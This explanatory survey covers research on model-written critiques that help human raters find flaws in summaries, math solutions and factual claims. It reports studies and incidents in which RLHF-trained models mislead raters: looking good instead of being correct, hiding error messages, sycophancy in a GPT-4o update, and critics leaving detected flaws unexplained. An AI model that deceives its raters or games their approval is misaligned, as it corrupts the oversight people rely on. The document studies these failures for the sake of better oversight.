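# Model-written critiques for summaries, mathematical solutions and factual claims

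## What a written critique is and how a rater uses it

A critique is a written statement that names a specific flaw in a text. "The summary leaves out that the funding is uncertain" is a critique, but "This summary is weak" is not, because it gives a reader nothing to check. Language models can write critiques of their own output or someone else's, and a person who has to judge the text can read them alongside it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI tried this on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and other researchers have since applied the idea to mathematical solutions and factual claims. Researchers hope critiques will help people catch flaws they would otherwise miss. Whether they do depends on how often the critiques are right and whether the person can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

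### Why people who judge model outputs need help

Developers train chat models partly on human judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters score or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A rater is anyone who judges the quality or correctness of a text, with or without help.

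Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. The first is the reward the developer wants, such as correctness, which experts without a time limit could supply at great expense. The second is the reward that ordinary raters give in the few minutes they have. The third is the reward model's prediction, which inherits those raters' weaknesses. Training directly raises only the third, and the other two may or may not rise with it.

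Raters are known to take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, and they tend to approve wrong answers that are assertive, flattering or long. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) points out that each new generation of models gives people longer and more complex outputs to judge, and that training then passes on the mistakes people make under time pressure. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes how this could lead to models whose outputs look good but contain errors that people "systematically fail to notice".

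In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this worry for raters who see only part of what a model did. In their set-up, the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and tends to prefer whichever course of events has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF therefore learns G_obs, the value the rater would infer from the observations alone, instead of the true value G, and a model that maximises G_obs does well by looking good. For example, if an assistant installs software and hides the error messages, a user who takes silence for success will reward it for hiding them. A rater who skims a ten-page answer is in a similar position to that user. Lang, Foote and colleagues showed, for observations without randomness, that when this kind of training yields a model that falls short of the best possible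 one, the model appears to perform better than it does, gives up some true value to make a good impression, or both.

It is less certain how strongly ordinary training produces the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please the user. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this and other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic. However, those clicks came from users, and Chandna and colleagues treat feedback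 from hired annotators as importantly different.

### Critics, verifiers and the errors they make

Critiques are one proposed remedy, since they can point the rater to a sentence they would otherwise have skimmed. A model that writes critiques is called a critic, and a critic that also gives a verdict (correct or incorrect) or a score on a step, a proof or a claim is called a verifier. The distinction matters because a rater can check a critique but can only believe or disbelieve a bare verdict.

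Precision and recall measure how good a critic is. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. If a text has eight flaws and a critic reports ten, of which six are real, the critic's precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) apply these measures to the smallest self-contained pieces of information in each critique. They count the share of pieces that are factual and how much of an ideal critique the pieces cover. Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to know every flaw in advance; Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write the ideal critique. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which concerns video captions, asks for critiques that are accurate and complete, which amounts to precision and recall. It also asks for constructive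 critiques that explain how to fix the error, though a rater who only has to judge a text doesn't need that explanation.

Critics invent problems. The request can be part of the cause, because a model told to find a flaw will usually supply one. Saunders and colleagues had their critic write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and proposed separate scores for deciding when to ask for a critique and for judging whether it was any good.

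Raters can rely on critiques too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance on AI advice in general as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An over-reliant rater marks down a sound proof because a critique describes a gap that isn't there, and so does worse than with no critique at all. An under-reliant rater dismisses a critique that identifies a real gap. A less obvious form of over-reliance is to deal with the three critiques on the screen and not look for errors they missed.

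The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates methods that use AI to help people evaluate complex work as having limited reliability so far. It adds that the public does not know how much developers use these methods to train the most advanced models.

### A valid and an invalid critique in each domain

Once critics are cheap to run, finding objections is no longer the hard part. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), a paper on AI help in scientific peer review, places the bottleneck in deciding which objections still stand after someone has checked the evidence. How a rater checks the evidence varies considerably with the kind of text, as three invented examples show. The first is a news item and a two-sentence summary of it.

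> **Source:** The council voted 5–2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. Work will start in March if the state approves the funding. Until the bridge reopens, buses will cross at Canal Road.
>
> **Summary:** The council has voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. Work will start in March.

A valid critique would be "The summary presents the March start as settled, but it depends on state funding." An invalid one would be "The summary reports a vote to close the bridge, but the council only discussed closing it." The two are equally plausible on their own, so the rater has to check the source text. Its second sentence confirms the valid critique, and its first sentence refutes the invalid one. Checking three sentences takes seconds, but checking a novel could take hours unless the critique quotes the passage it relies on. Some critiques of summaries still require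 judgement after the check. For example, "The summary omits the bus diversion" is true, but the rater has to decide whether a two-sentence summary needed to mention it.

The second example is a solution to the equation x² = 3x.

> Line 1: x² = 3x
>
> Line 2: Divide both sides by x, which gives x = 3.
>
> Line 3: So the only solution is x = 3.

A valid critique would be "Line 2 divides by x, which is not allowed when x = 0, and so loses the solution x = 0." An invalid one would be "Line 2 should take a square root, which gives a second solution, x = −3." The rater has no source to consult and has to check whether line 2 follows from line 1 for every possible x. It doesn't, because x = 0 satisfies the equation (0 = 0) but is missing from line 2. Substituting −3 gives 9 on one side and −9 on the other, so −3 is not a solution. Both critiques imply the correct verdict, that the written solution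 is wrong, so a verifier can score full marks for its verdict while pointing at a flaw that does not exist. This example is easier to check than most because a rater can settle it by substituting a number, which is rarely possible for a step in a long proof.

The third is a factual sentence about the episode with GPT-4o.

> OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it a week later.

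The critique "The withdrawal began three days later, on April 28" is valid, while "OpenAI finished the release on April 24, not April 25" is invalid. The rater can't check either one from the sentence alone, and has to find outside evidence, decide whether to trust it and read it carefully. According to OpenAI, the release started on April 24 and finished on April 25. A rater who searches for the date, sees "April 24th" on the company's page and stops there will accept the invalid critique.

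### How many accepted critiques are valid

A little arithmetic shows how much the rater's checking is worth. Let p be the critic's precision, a the rate at which raters accept valid critiques, and b the rate at which they accept invalid ones. Out of all critiques, a fraction pa is both valid and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)b is invalid and accepted anyway. So:

share of accepted critiques that are valid = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

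If a critic has p = 0.6 and its raters have a = 0.9, then 60 of every 100 critiques are valid and the raters accept 54 of those. If the raters also accept half of the 40 invalid ones (b = 0.5), they accept 74 in total, of which about 73% are valid. If they accept only a tenth of the invalid ones (b = 0.1), they accept 58 in total, of which about 93% are valid. To get the same improvement from a better critic, with b still at 0.5, a developer would have to raise the critic's precision from 60% to about 88%.

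Being equally suspicious of all critiques does not raise the share of accepted critiques that are valid. A rater who halves both rates, to a = 0.45 and b = 0.25, still gets a share of 73%, but now rejects 33 of the 60 valid critiques. For a given p, the share depends only on the ratio of a to b. If a and b are equal, the share stays at p, however strict the rater is.

The formula has the same form as the one for the chance that a positive medical test is right. That chance can be surprisingly low when the disease is rare, even if the test is accurate. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an illustration from Germany's public health institute, about a rapid coronavirus test that detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of uninfected people. If one person in ten has the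 virus, 81.6% of positive results are right, but if five in 10,000 have it, only 2% are. A critic's precision also depends on what it reads, and a critic that does well on error-ridden drafts may do badly on nearly clean ones. If p drops to 0.2, the share of accepted critiques that are valid is 31% for the raters with b = 0.5 and 69% for those with b = 0.1, so careful checking matters more as the texts get better.

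The formula omits flaws that nobody reports. With a recall of 75% and a = 0.9, critiques alert the rater to roughly two thirds of the real flaws, and the rater has to find the rest unaided.

The value of b seems to depend mostly on how easily a person can check the critique. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an AI's explanation helps a decision-maker only as far as it allows them to verify the AI's recommendation. If an AI merely asserts that there is a way through a maze, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it highlights the path, the person can trace it. The critique "Line 2 divides by x, which could be 0" is like the highlighted path, while "the argument lacks rigour" is like the bare assertion. Fok and Weld add that a highlighted path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Similarly, a rater who refutes a bad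 critique has not shown that the text is sound.

Saunders and colleagues say the whole approach assumes that judging the help is easier than judging the original work. They give the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm than to find. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes a similar point about sudoku puzzles, which are slow to solve but trivial to check. But the assumption can fail, and the effort of checking also affects what people do. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe over-reliance as at least partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with the task against what they gain by getting it right. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that rating a single critique took about 5 to 15 minutes on average, even when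 both the critique and the position it attacked were short. A rater with dozens of answers to get through is unlikely to spend that long on each objection, and the less they check, the closer their b gets to their a.

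## Whether critiques help raters find flaws in summaries

Most of what researchers know about critiques of summaries comes from a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a model to criticise summaries, showed its critiques to some raters and not to others, and counted the flaws each group reported. The raters who saw critiques reported about 50% more flaws. But there is much less evidence that critiques make raters better at judging summaries, which is not quite the same as reporting more flaws.

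### One model that writes summaries and criticises them

The experiment used topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text rather than the whole. Contractors hired by OpenAI wrote more than 6,000 topic-based questions and answers about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They avoided questions that a keyword search could answer, and usually included one about a topic the text did not cover, where the correct answer was blank.

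Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on several related tasks. The table shows these tasks applied to one of the paper's examples, a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. Only the last words reveal that he is Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft.

| Task | Output in the example |
|---|---|
| Answer the question "Summarize the story's setting" | A summary that sets the story in a medieval kingdom |
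| Say whether the answer has a flaw | Yes |
| Write a critique of the answer | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." |
| Say whether the critique is valid and helpful | Yes |
| Refine the answer in light of the critique | A summary that sets the story in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft |

Contractors did each task by hand, and the model learned to predict what they had written. This had to happen in rounds, because contractors could not criticise model-written summaries or rate model-written critiques until a model could write them. The final training set included about 15,000 critiques of topic-based summaries and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. The writer of each critique graded the flaw as minor, medium, major or critical.

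The experiment used one model for everything because a developer trying to supervise its best model has no stronger one to call on. If a stronger model had criticised a weaker one, the experiment would have shown only that a more capable model can correct a less capable one. Saunders and colleagues point out that because their critic learned by imitating contractors, it was unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written.

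For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers used the model's probabilities instead of a plain answer. A critique's helpfulness score is:

helpfulness score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

P(Yes) is the probability the model assigns to "yes, this critique is valid and helpful". So a score of 0.9 means the model predicts that a contractor would very probably approve the critique.

### The test with planted flaws

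Each question in the test had three summaries: one by the model, an honest one by a contractor, and a misleading one by the same contractor, with a flaw they had tried to make hard to spot. Each summary went to one rater with critiques and one without. The six raters were all different people, so that nobody had seen the text before. The passages were longer than those in the training data because the researchers wanted enough text for critiques to make a difference.

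Raters had no time limit and read only as much of the passage as they needed. They had to write down every critique they could think of, then rate the summary from 1 to 7. Raters who had help also saw eight critiques from the model (fewer if some were duplicates), listed with their helpfulness scores from highest to lowest. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there.

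A rater who copies down critiques will end up with a longer list even if half of it is wrong. To address this, Saunders and colleagues included misleading summaries, each with a flaw its writer had planted. They asked each writer to check whether the raters had found that flaw, and to judge whether the raters' other critiques were valid.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
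| Model-written summaries in which the rater reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (7 is perfect) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The planted flaws are the best evidence in the paper because finding them does not depend on anyone's taste. Each of the two percentages has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point gap is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

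In one example, a contractor summarised the duties of Azerbaijan's prosecutors and interior ministry, and slipped in the claim that the ministry prevents offences by judges. The passage gave the ministry no authority over judges. The rater who worked without the model's critiques missed this and wrote two critiques about duties that the summary left out. The rater who saw the model's critiques copied one that objected to the claim about judges and graded the error as major, but both raters gave the summary 5 out of 7.

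Critiques made little difference to how long raters took. In an earlier trial, raters averaged about 6.3 minutes both without critiques and with eight. With four critiques they averaged 5.8 minutes, but the increase in reported flaws was only a little over half as large as with eight. Equal times are a limited control because raters decided when to stop, so the experiment doesn't show what unassisted raters would have found if they had been made to keep looking.

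### What the extra critiques were worth

Raters who saw critiques reported more flaws at every level of severity, but most of the additional flaws were minor. Most were also omissions, with a smaller rise in reports of inaccuracies. This problem is specific to summaries, because any summary leaves things out and a critic can always find something that it "should mention".

In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, the model wrote eight critiques of a short summary of Noël Oakeshott's family. Six were about missing details of her four children, such as their names, and a contractor marked all six as helpful. A developer who trained a model to avoid critiques like these might just get longer summaries. The seventh critique was that the summary left out her father's opposition to her marriage. The contractor rejected it, although it had a helpfulness score of 0.83.

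The share of critiques that were valid barely fell when raters had help, but these raters wrote more critiques altogether, so they also wrote more invalid ones. The figures in the table imply that the number of invalid critiques per misleading summary rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39. This increase matters if a developer uses the critiques to decide which summaries to reject.

The raters seem to have filtered out some bad critiques. Of the assisted raters' critiques, 71% were valid. The paper's appendix shows the model's 70 critiques of ten random summaries, and contractors marked only 39 of them (56%) as helpful. This comparison is rough because the appendix sample is small and covers different summaries, and "helpful" is a slightly different test from "valid".

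Raters without help also report flaws that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers compared short highlights with the longer descriptions they came from. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks. Experts checked a sample of the passages that workers had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half. *Real-World Summarization* suggests that workers marked details as wrong when they couldn't quickly find them in the source. A critic that invents some flaws may therefore still compare well with a hurried, unaided rater.

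Raters with help seem to have searched less for flaws themselves. They copied about as many critiques from the model as unassisted raters wrote in total, and edited only 15% of those they copied. Since their total was only about 50% higher, they must have written roughly half as many critiques themselves as unassisted raters did. Much of this is harmless, because there is no point in writing out a flaw that is already on the screen, but raters who search less can also miss flaws. In another of the paper's random examples, the narrator of a story finds a co-worker dead beside a golf cart. In the model's summary, the narrator walks to the cart. The rater without help objected that the narrator runs, called this a major error and gave the summary 4 out of 7. The rater with help didn't mention the error, copied a vague complaint about "extraneous information" that had a helpfulness score of only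 0.16, and gave the summary 6.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that there is no firm standard for what counts as a good summary or a good critique. When contractors compared critiques, they agreed with each other about 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They agreed no more often about critiques than about summaries, which does not support the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than the work they assess.

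The task was also easy. OpenAI noted in its announcement that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries. Critiques might help more on a harder task, where raters have more room to improve, but they might also do more harm, because bad critiques would be harder to refute. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger. Saunders and colleagues also found that the model could detect some flaws it couldn't put into words, and the experiment doesn't address those.

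### Finding flaws and choosing the better summary

The most direct test of critiques would be whether they help raters choose the better of two summaries faster and more accurately, judged against careful readers' choices. Saunders and colleagues began with a similar test, which they describe briefly in an appendix.

Researchers had raters compare summaries with and without critiques, and took the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the right answer. Critiques sped up the comparisons. Human-written critiques also made raters more accurate by a statistically significant margin, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise. Getting a clear result would have taken much more labelling, so they dropped the task and asked raters to list flaws instead.

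The result with human-written critiques suggests that the method could detect a real benefit, and that the model's critiques in 2022 were not good enough to provide one as large. The standard of correctness may also partly explain the smaller benefit measured for the model's critiques. If all five unassisted raters miss a flaw, their combined judgement will omit it, and a rater who finds it with the help of a critique may be marked wrong. Critiques would then appear least useful for flaws that unassisted raters miss, which is where they matter most.

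The drop in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 doesn't show whether critiques help either. If critiques took 0.7 points off every summary, the order of the summaries would stay the same, and a reward model trained on which summary raters prefer would learn nothing new. Critiques help with a comparison only if they lower the worse summary's rating more than the better one's, and a critic that can find a missing detail in almost any summary may not do that.

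The experiment is a promising early result because it shows that a model can point people to real flaws they would have missed, including flaws in its own summaries. But it doesn't show that raters with critiques choose better summaries, so it doesn't establish that the method would improve training.

### A critic trained on code and tried on other text

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into model-written programs and then rated critiques of those programs, so they knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Most of the paper is about code, but one short experiment covers the other tasks that people give ChatGPT.

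The researchers had CriticGPT critique a large set of ChatGPT's training examples, mostly unrelated to code, that a rater had called "flawless". Where a critique reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers a first rater had called flawless.

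The 24% and 6% are shares of different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as good at catching overlooked flaws. The 24% refers only to answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% refers to all the answers that got a second rating. If CriticGPT reported a problem in a fraction f of the answers, reviewers with critiques downgraded 0.24 × f of the whole set, which is more than 6% only if f is above a quarter. The paper does not give f. The comparison does show that the answers CriticGPT flagged were more likely to be downgraded than flawless-rated answers in general.

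A second difficulty is that reviewers saw the critique before they changed the rating, and these answers had no planted flaws to check the new ratings against. Some reviewers may have lowered a rating because of a problem that did not exist. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing a flaw that the critic has invented.

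Even so, a critic trained mostly on code found problems in ordinary answers that a rater had already approved. It might be most useful for deciding which answers to review again. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly with their reward model, they caught problems more often and saw fewer invented ones. A false alarm would then mostly waste a second reviewer's time, provided that reviewer doesn't simply defer to the critique.

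In June 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to bring critics like this into its raters' labeling process. McAleese and colleagues had not tested whether that would produce better models. They say the ideal experiment would train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, but that this would be too expensive. They also caution that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, which the trained model could pick up if they are consistent.

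### Later experiments on summaries

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) is the closest successor to the 2022 experiment. It used 96 model-written summaries of 32 amateur stories from Reddit, which three groups of three people checked for errors. The first group, freelancers, checked each summary sentence by sentence. The second group, three of the paper's authors, judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements. The third group, also freelancers, judged whole summaries after reading a list of possible errors that GPT-4 had written, and had to explain in writing why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion.

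The researchers then removed false errors from the third group's list and merged the errors all three groups had found. By this standard, 60 summaries were flawed and 36 were sound. All three groups caught 20 of the flawed ones, and the other 40 count as hard.

| Who checked the summaries | Hard flawed summaries caught (of 40) | Sound summaries marked as flawed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 15 | 0 |
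| The paper's authors | 23 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 30 | 15 |

Freelancers who read GPT-4's suggestions caught more of the hard cases than researchers who specialise in this kind of error. Without the suggestions, six flawed summaries would have passed as sound. One contained the kind of error people rarely notice unless someone points it out: it said that a man turned the heroine down and called her a "Karen", but in the story the man's husband used the insult.

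But the same freelancers marked 15 of the 36 sound summaries as flawed. In one case GPT-4 suggested three errors, none of them real. The freelancers rejected two and accepted the third, that a character was not really a victim of a curse because the curse was aimed at her father. In the story, she clearly suffers from it too. Subbiah and colleagues concluded that people are "highly influenced by the model suggestions". They recommend using such suggestions to find as many errors as possible, as long as someone checks the results afterwards.

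The freelancers with suggestions scored 71% on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed. The freelancers without suggestions scored 79% and the authors 86%. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the merged standard accepted every error that the authors and the freelancers without suggestions reported, so by definition neither group could raise a false alarm. The freelancers without suggestions also worked sentence by sentence, while those with suggestions judged whole summaries, so the suggestions were not the only difference between them. Still, 15 false alarms out of 36 is too many for these problems to fully explain.

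Saunders and colleagues saw hardly any fall in the share of valid critiques, so the two studies seem to disagree. One likely reason is that Saunders and colleagues checked validity only on the misleading summaries, all of which contained a planted flaw. The story study included sound summaries, in which every reported error is false.

In a larger study the same year, *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers checked more than 8,000 sentences from summaries for factual errors. The study measured agreement between workers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.28 when relevant parts of the source were highlighted, 0.55 when workers also saw a model's verdict on the sentence, and 0.63 when they saw the model's one-sentence reason as well.

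Higher agreement could mean that the reasons helped people see the same real errors, or that everyone followed the model even when it was wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that the workers did not copy the model blindly, because they rejected about 19% of the errors it reported and found errors in about 2.6% of the sentences it had marked as correct. They also planted tasks with known answers to catch workers who always agreed with the model. These results and checks do not show how often the workers were right when they agreed with it.

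The choice of raters can matter at least as much as the help they get, because a critique can't help much if the rater isn't reading. In a preliminary test for the story study, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated 97% of the summaries faithful to the story, while freelancers from Upwork rated 64% faithful and the authors rated 45% faithful.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 show model-written critiques to people judging summaries. This gap matters because both critic models and summaries have changed a lot since GPT-4. Most related work either studies critiques without measuring their effect on raters or has people judge a different kind of text.

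In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people assessed 1,920 pieces of model-written feedback on stories. This measured the quality of the feedback, not whether it makes anyone a better judge. Participants wrote their own feedback before they saw the model's, which is a useful precaution because a rater who has already looked for flaws is less likely to stop at the ones the model points out. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) suggests research on having one AI attack and another defend the notes that users add to misleading social media posts, so that raters don't go by how persuasive a note sounds, but it doesn't test the idea. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people each assessed the same AI critique of one conference paper and then rated the paper, which is too few people to measure any effect.

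Ground truth has also become harder to establish. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and found that, on average, about 9% of a model's sentences could be confirmed only with outside knowledge. For example, a news story said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected six green jackets, and the summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times, which golf followers know is the same thing. The critique "The article doesn't say he won the Masters" would be true, but raters could reasonably disagree about whether it identifies a flaw. They also found outright errors in about 6% of sentences even from strong models such as GPT-5, so a critic that objected to everything the source doesn't state could raise more debatable complaints than real ones.

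In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a user study, participants judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. Some had the full document, some had passages picked out by a search tool, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. The passages and the explanations both made people faster. Participants with passages did about as well as those with the full document, but those with explanations trusted them too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long. The explanations differ from critiques because they could endorse an answer as well as fault it, but they put the reader in a similar position.

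Help that only points to a possible error seems to carry less risk, at least in translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave annotators translations in which software had marked suspicious phrases without arguing for any of the marks. Annotators spent 31 seconds per error instead of 71, with no loss of quality and little sign that they were just accepting the marks. Saunders and colleagues had tried a version of this by adding supporting quotations to their critiques. The quotations didn't help raters find more flaws, but they saved a little under a minute per summary. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the source saved almost as much time.

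## Flaws in summaries that critics miss or cannot explain

A critic that fails to report a flaw may have missed it, or may have detected that something was wrong without being able to say what. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure how much a model detects but doesn't explain. Later research has mostly tested detection, and has found that models detect unsupported statements far more easily than omissions.

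### Comparing generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating an answer (G), discriminating between sound and flawed answers (D), and critiquing an answer (C). An answer, a probability and a critique have no common scale, so the researchers scored each ability by how much it improves a choice. The model writes N answers to the same question, and one of them has to be picked:

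- **G:** Pick an answer at random.
- **D:** Pick the answer that the model rates as least likely to contain a flaw.
- **C:** Have the model write a critique of each answer, ask a person whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and pick the answer that comes off best.

The score is how often the picked answer beats a random one, with a tie counting as half a win. G therefore always scores 50%.

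Even a perfect chooser can't win every time, because the random answer is sometimes the best one. Saunders and colleagues state the ceiling without deriving it, but it follows if the random answer is one of the same N. With probability 1/N it is the best answer, so the chooser's pick meets itself and scores a half. Otherwise the pick wins. So:

highest possible win rate = (1 − 1/N) × 1 + (1/N) × ½ = 1 − 1/(2N)

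For N = 2, which the researchers used for their main results, this is 75%. The formula assumes that one answer is always better than the others. In arithmetic, two answers are often both right or both wrong, which lowers the ceiling. If half of all answers are right, a perfect chooser between two answers reaches only 62.5%.

Measuring how well a discriminator chooses among answers to the same question prevents it from scoring well just by recognising hard questions, whose answers tend to be flawed. Plain accuracy would have been a simpler measure, but it doesn't prevent this.

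The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a story, one with the wrong ending. If the model gives that summary a high probability of being flawed, D picks the other one. But if the model's critique of that summary only mentions a missing name, the person checking the critique has no reason to reject the summary, and C may pick the one with the wrong ending.

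The researchers measured the gap on summaries and on simpler tasks where a program could check both answers and critiques.

| Task | What a critique has to name | Discriminator-critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summaries | Any flaw in the summary | Positive, and about the same for small and large models |
| 3-SAT: set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds | A clause that doesn't hold | Positive |
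| Addition of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

D and C both beat random choice on all these tasks, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. The gap had no consistent relation to model size. It may have narrowed as models got larger on most of the simpler tasks, but it widened on reading comprehension.

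The gap can be negative, as if a model could state flaws it can't detect, because C gets outside help. A model that has little idea whether a sum is right can still guess that the sixth digit should be 4, and the program then checks the guess. D has to rely on the model's own probability. Saunders and colleagues consider this help a real advantage of having a person check critiques. They suspected that C would fall below D on these tasks if the model had to rate its own critiques, but did not test this.

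This makes the positive gap for summaries more striking, because C was measured with the same kind of help and was still lower than D. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved C, but it still seemed lower than D.

### What a discriminator detects without explaining

One worrying interpretation of the gap is that the model has information about real flaws but leaves it out of its critiques. Training a model against such critiques would reward summaries whose flaws the critic can't explain.

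The other reading is that the discriminator relies on cues that are not flaws, such as writing style. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise which contractor wrote an answer, and some contractors' answers have more flaws than others'. Since the models learned to summarise by imitating contractors, their own answers could plausibly carry traces of those styles. Such a cue predicts flaws on average, but "this sounds like a careless writer" gives a rater no specific flaw to check, and a careless writer's summary may be sound. People also make judgements they struggle to explain, such as telling at a glance that a photograph shows a cat and not a dog.

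A second experiment in the paper makes it less likely that writing style is the whole explanation. The same contractor wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with planted flaws, and the researchers tested how well their largest model could tell them apart. Recognising the writer would not have helped, although people may write differently when they plant an error. The model's estimate of whether a summary was flawed still picked the honest one more reliably than the score of its best critique did. Generating more critiques to choose from helped, but accuracy appeared to level off below that of the flaw estimate.

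Both explanations may be partly right, and the size of the gap doesn't show how much each contributes. The gap also depends on the raters who decide which summary is better. If they consistently miss certain flaws, a discriminator trained on their judgements will probably miss them too, and the gap will not include those flaws.

### Larger models as critics of their own answers

A model that improves at writing summaries might become harder to supervise because its remaining flaws are subtler. Saunders and colleagues tested this with five models of different capability. The share of answers in which contractors found nothing to criticise was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the strongest. Even when contractors had found a flaw in an answer, any given critic had more difficulty criticising it if it came from a stronger model.

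The larger models nevertheless wrote helpful critiques of their own answers more often than the smaller models did, because their skill as critics grew faster than the difficulty of critiquing their answers. This is compatible with a constant discriminator-critique gap, because the models also became better discriminators.

The trend may not be general. The training data contained more critiques of answers from capable models, which may have favoured the larger critics, though the researchers thought this effect was minor. The results on the simpler tasks were less clear. The researchers also did not know whether the trend would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning, as is now common. Their best critic wrote helpful critiques less often than people did.

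### Statements the source does not support

More recent work measures how often models detect specific kinds of flaws. Most of it uses judges, models that give a verdict or score and, like the discriminator above, don't have to explain it.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five openly available models judge whether the source supported each sentence in short summaries from four benchmarks. The summaries averaged between two and nine sentences. An annotator who couldn't see the models' verdicts checked 492 of the sentences. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the worst disagreed on up to 29%. All five are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026.

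When unsupported sentences are rare, even a judge with a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If 10 sentences in 100 are unsupported and the judge is wrong about 10% of both the supported and the unsupported sentences, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags 9, so its precision is 50%.

Agreement between judges seems to help identify real errors. Zhang and colleagues looked at summaries that people had labelled as faithful but in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. In a sample of these, the annotator confirmed errors in 61 (78%) of the 78 sentences that all five had flagged. Some of the errors were scraps of website text that had leaked into a summary, which might be easier for a critic to spot than a distorted fact.

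This result also casts doubt on the human labels. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. On two of the benchmarks, however, people's labels followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the worst verdict for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. People apparently tend to pass a summary that is mostly right. On a benchmark built on such labels, a critique that correctly identifies the one bad sentence in an otherwise good summary will count as a false alarm.

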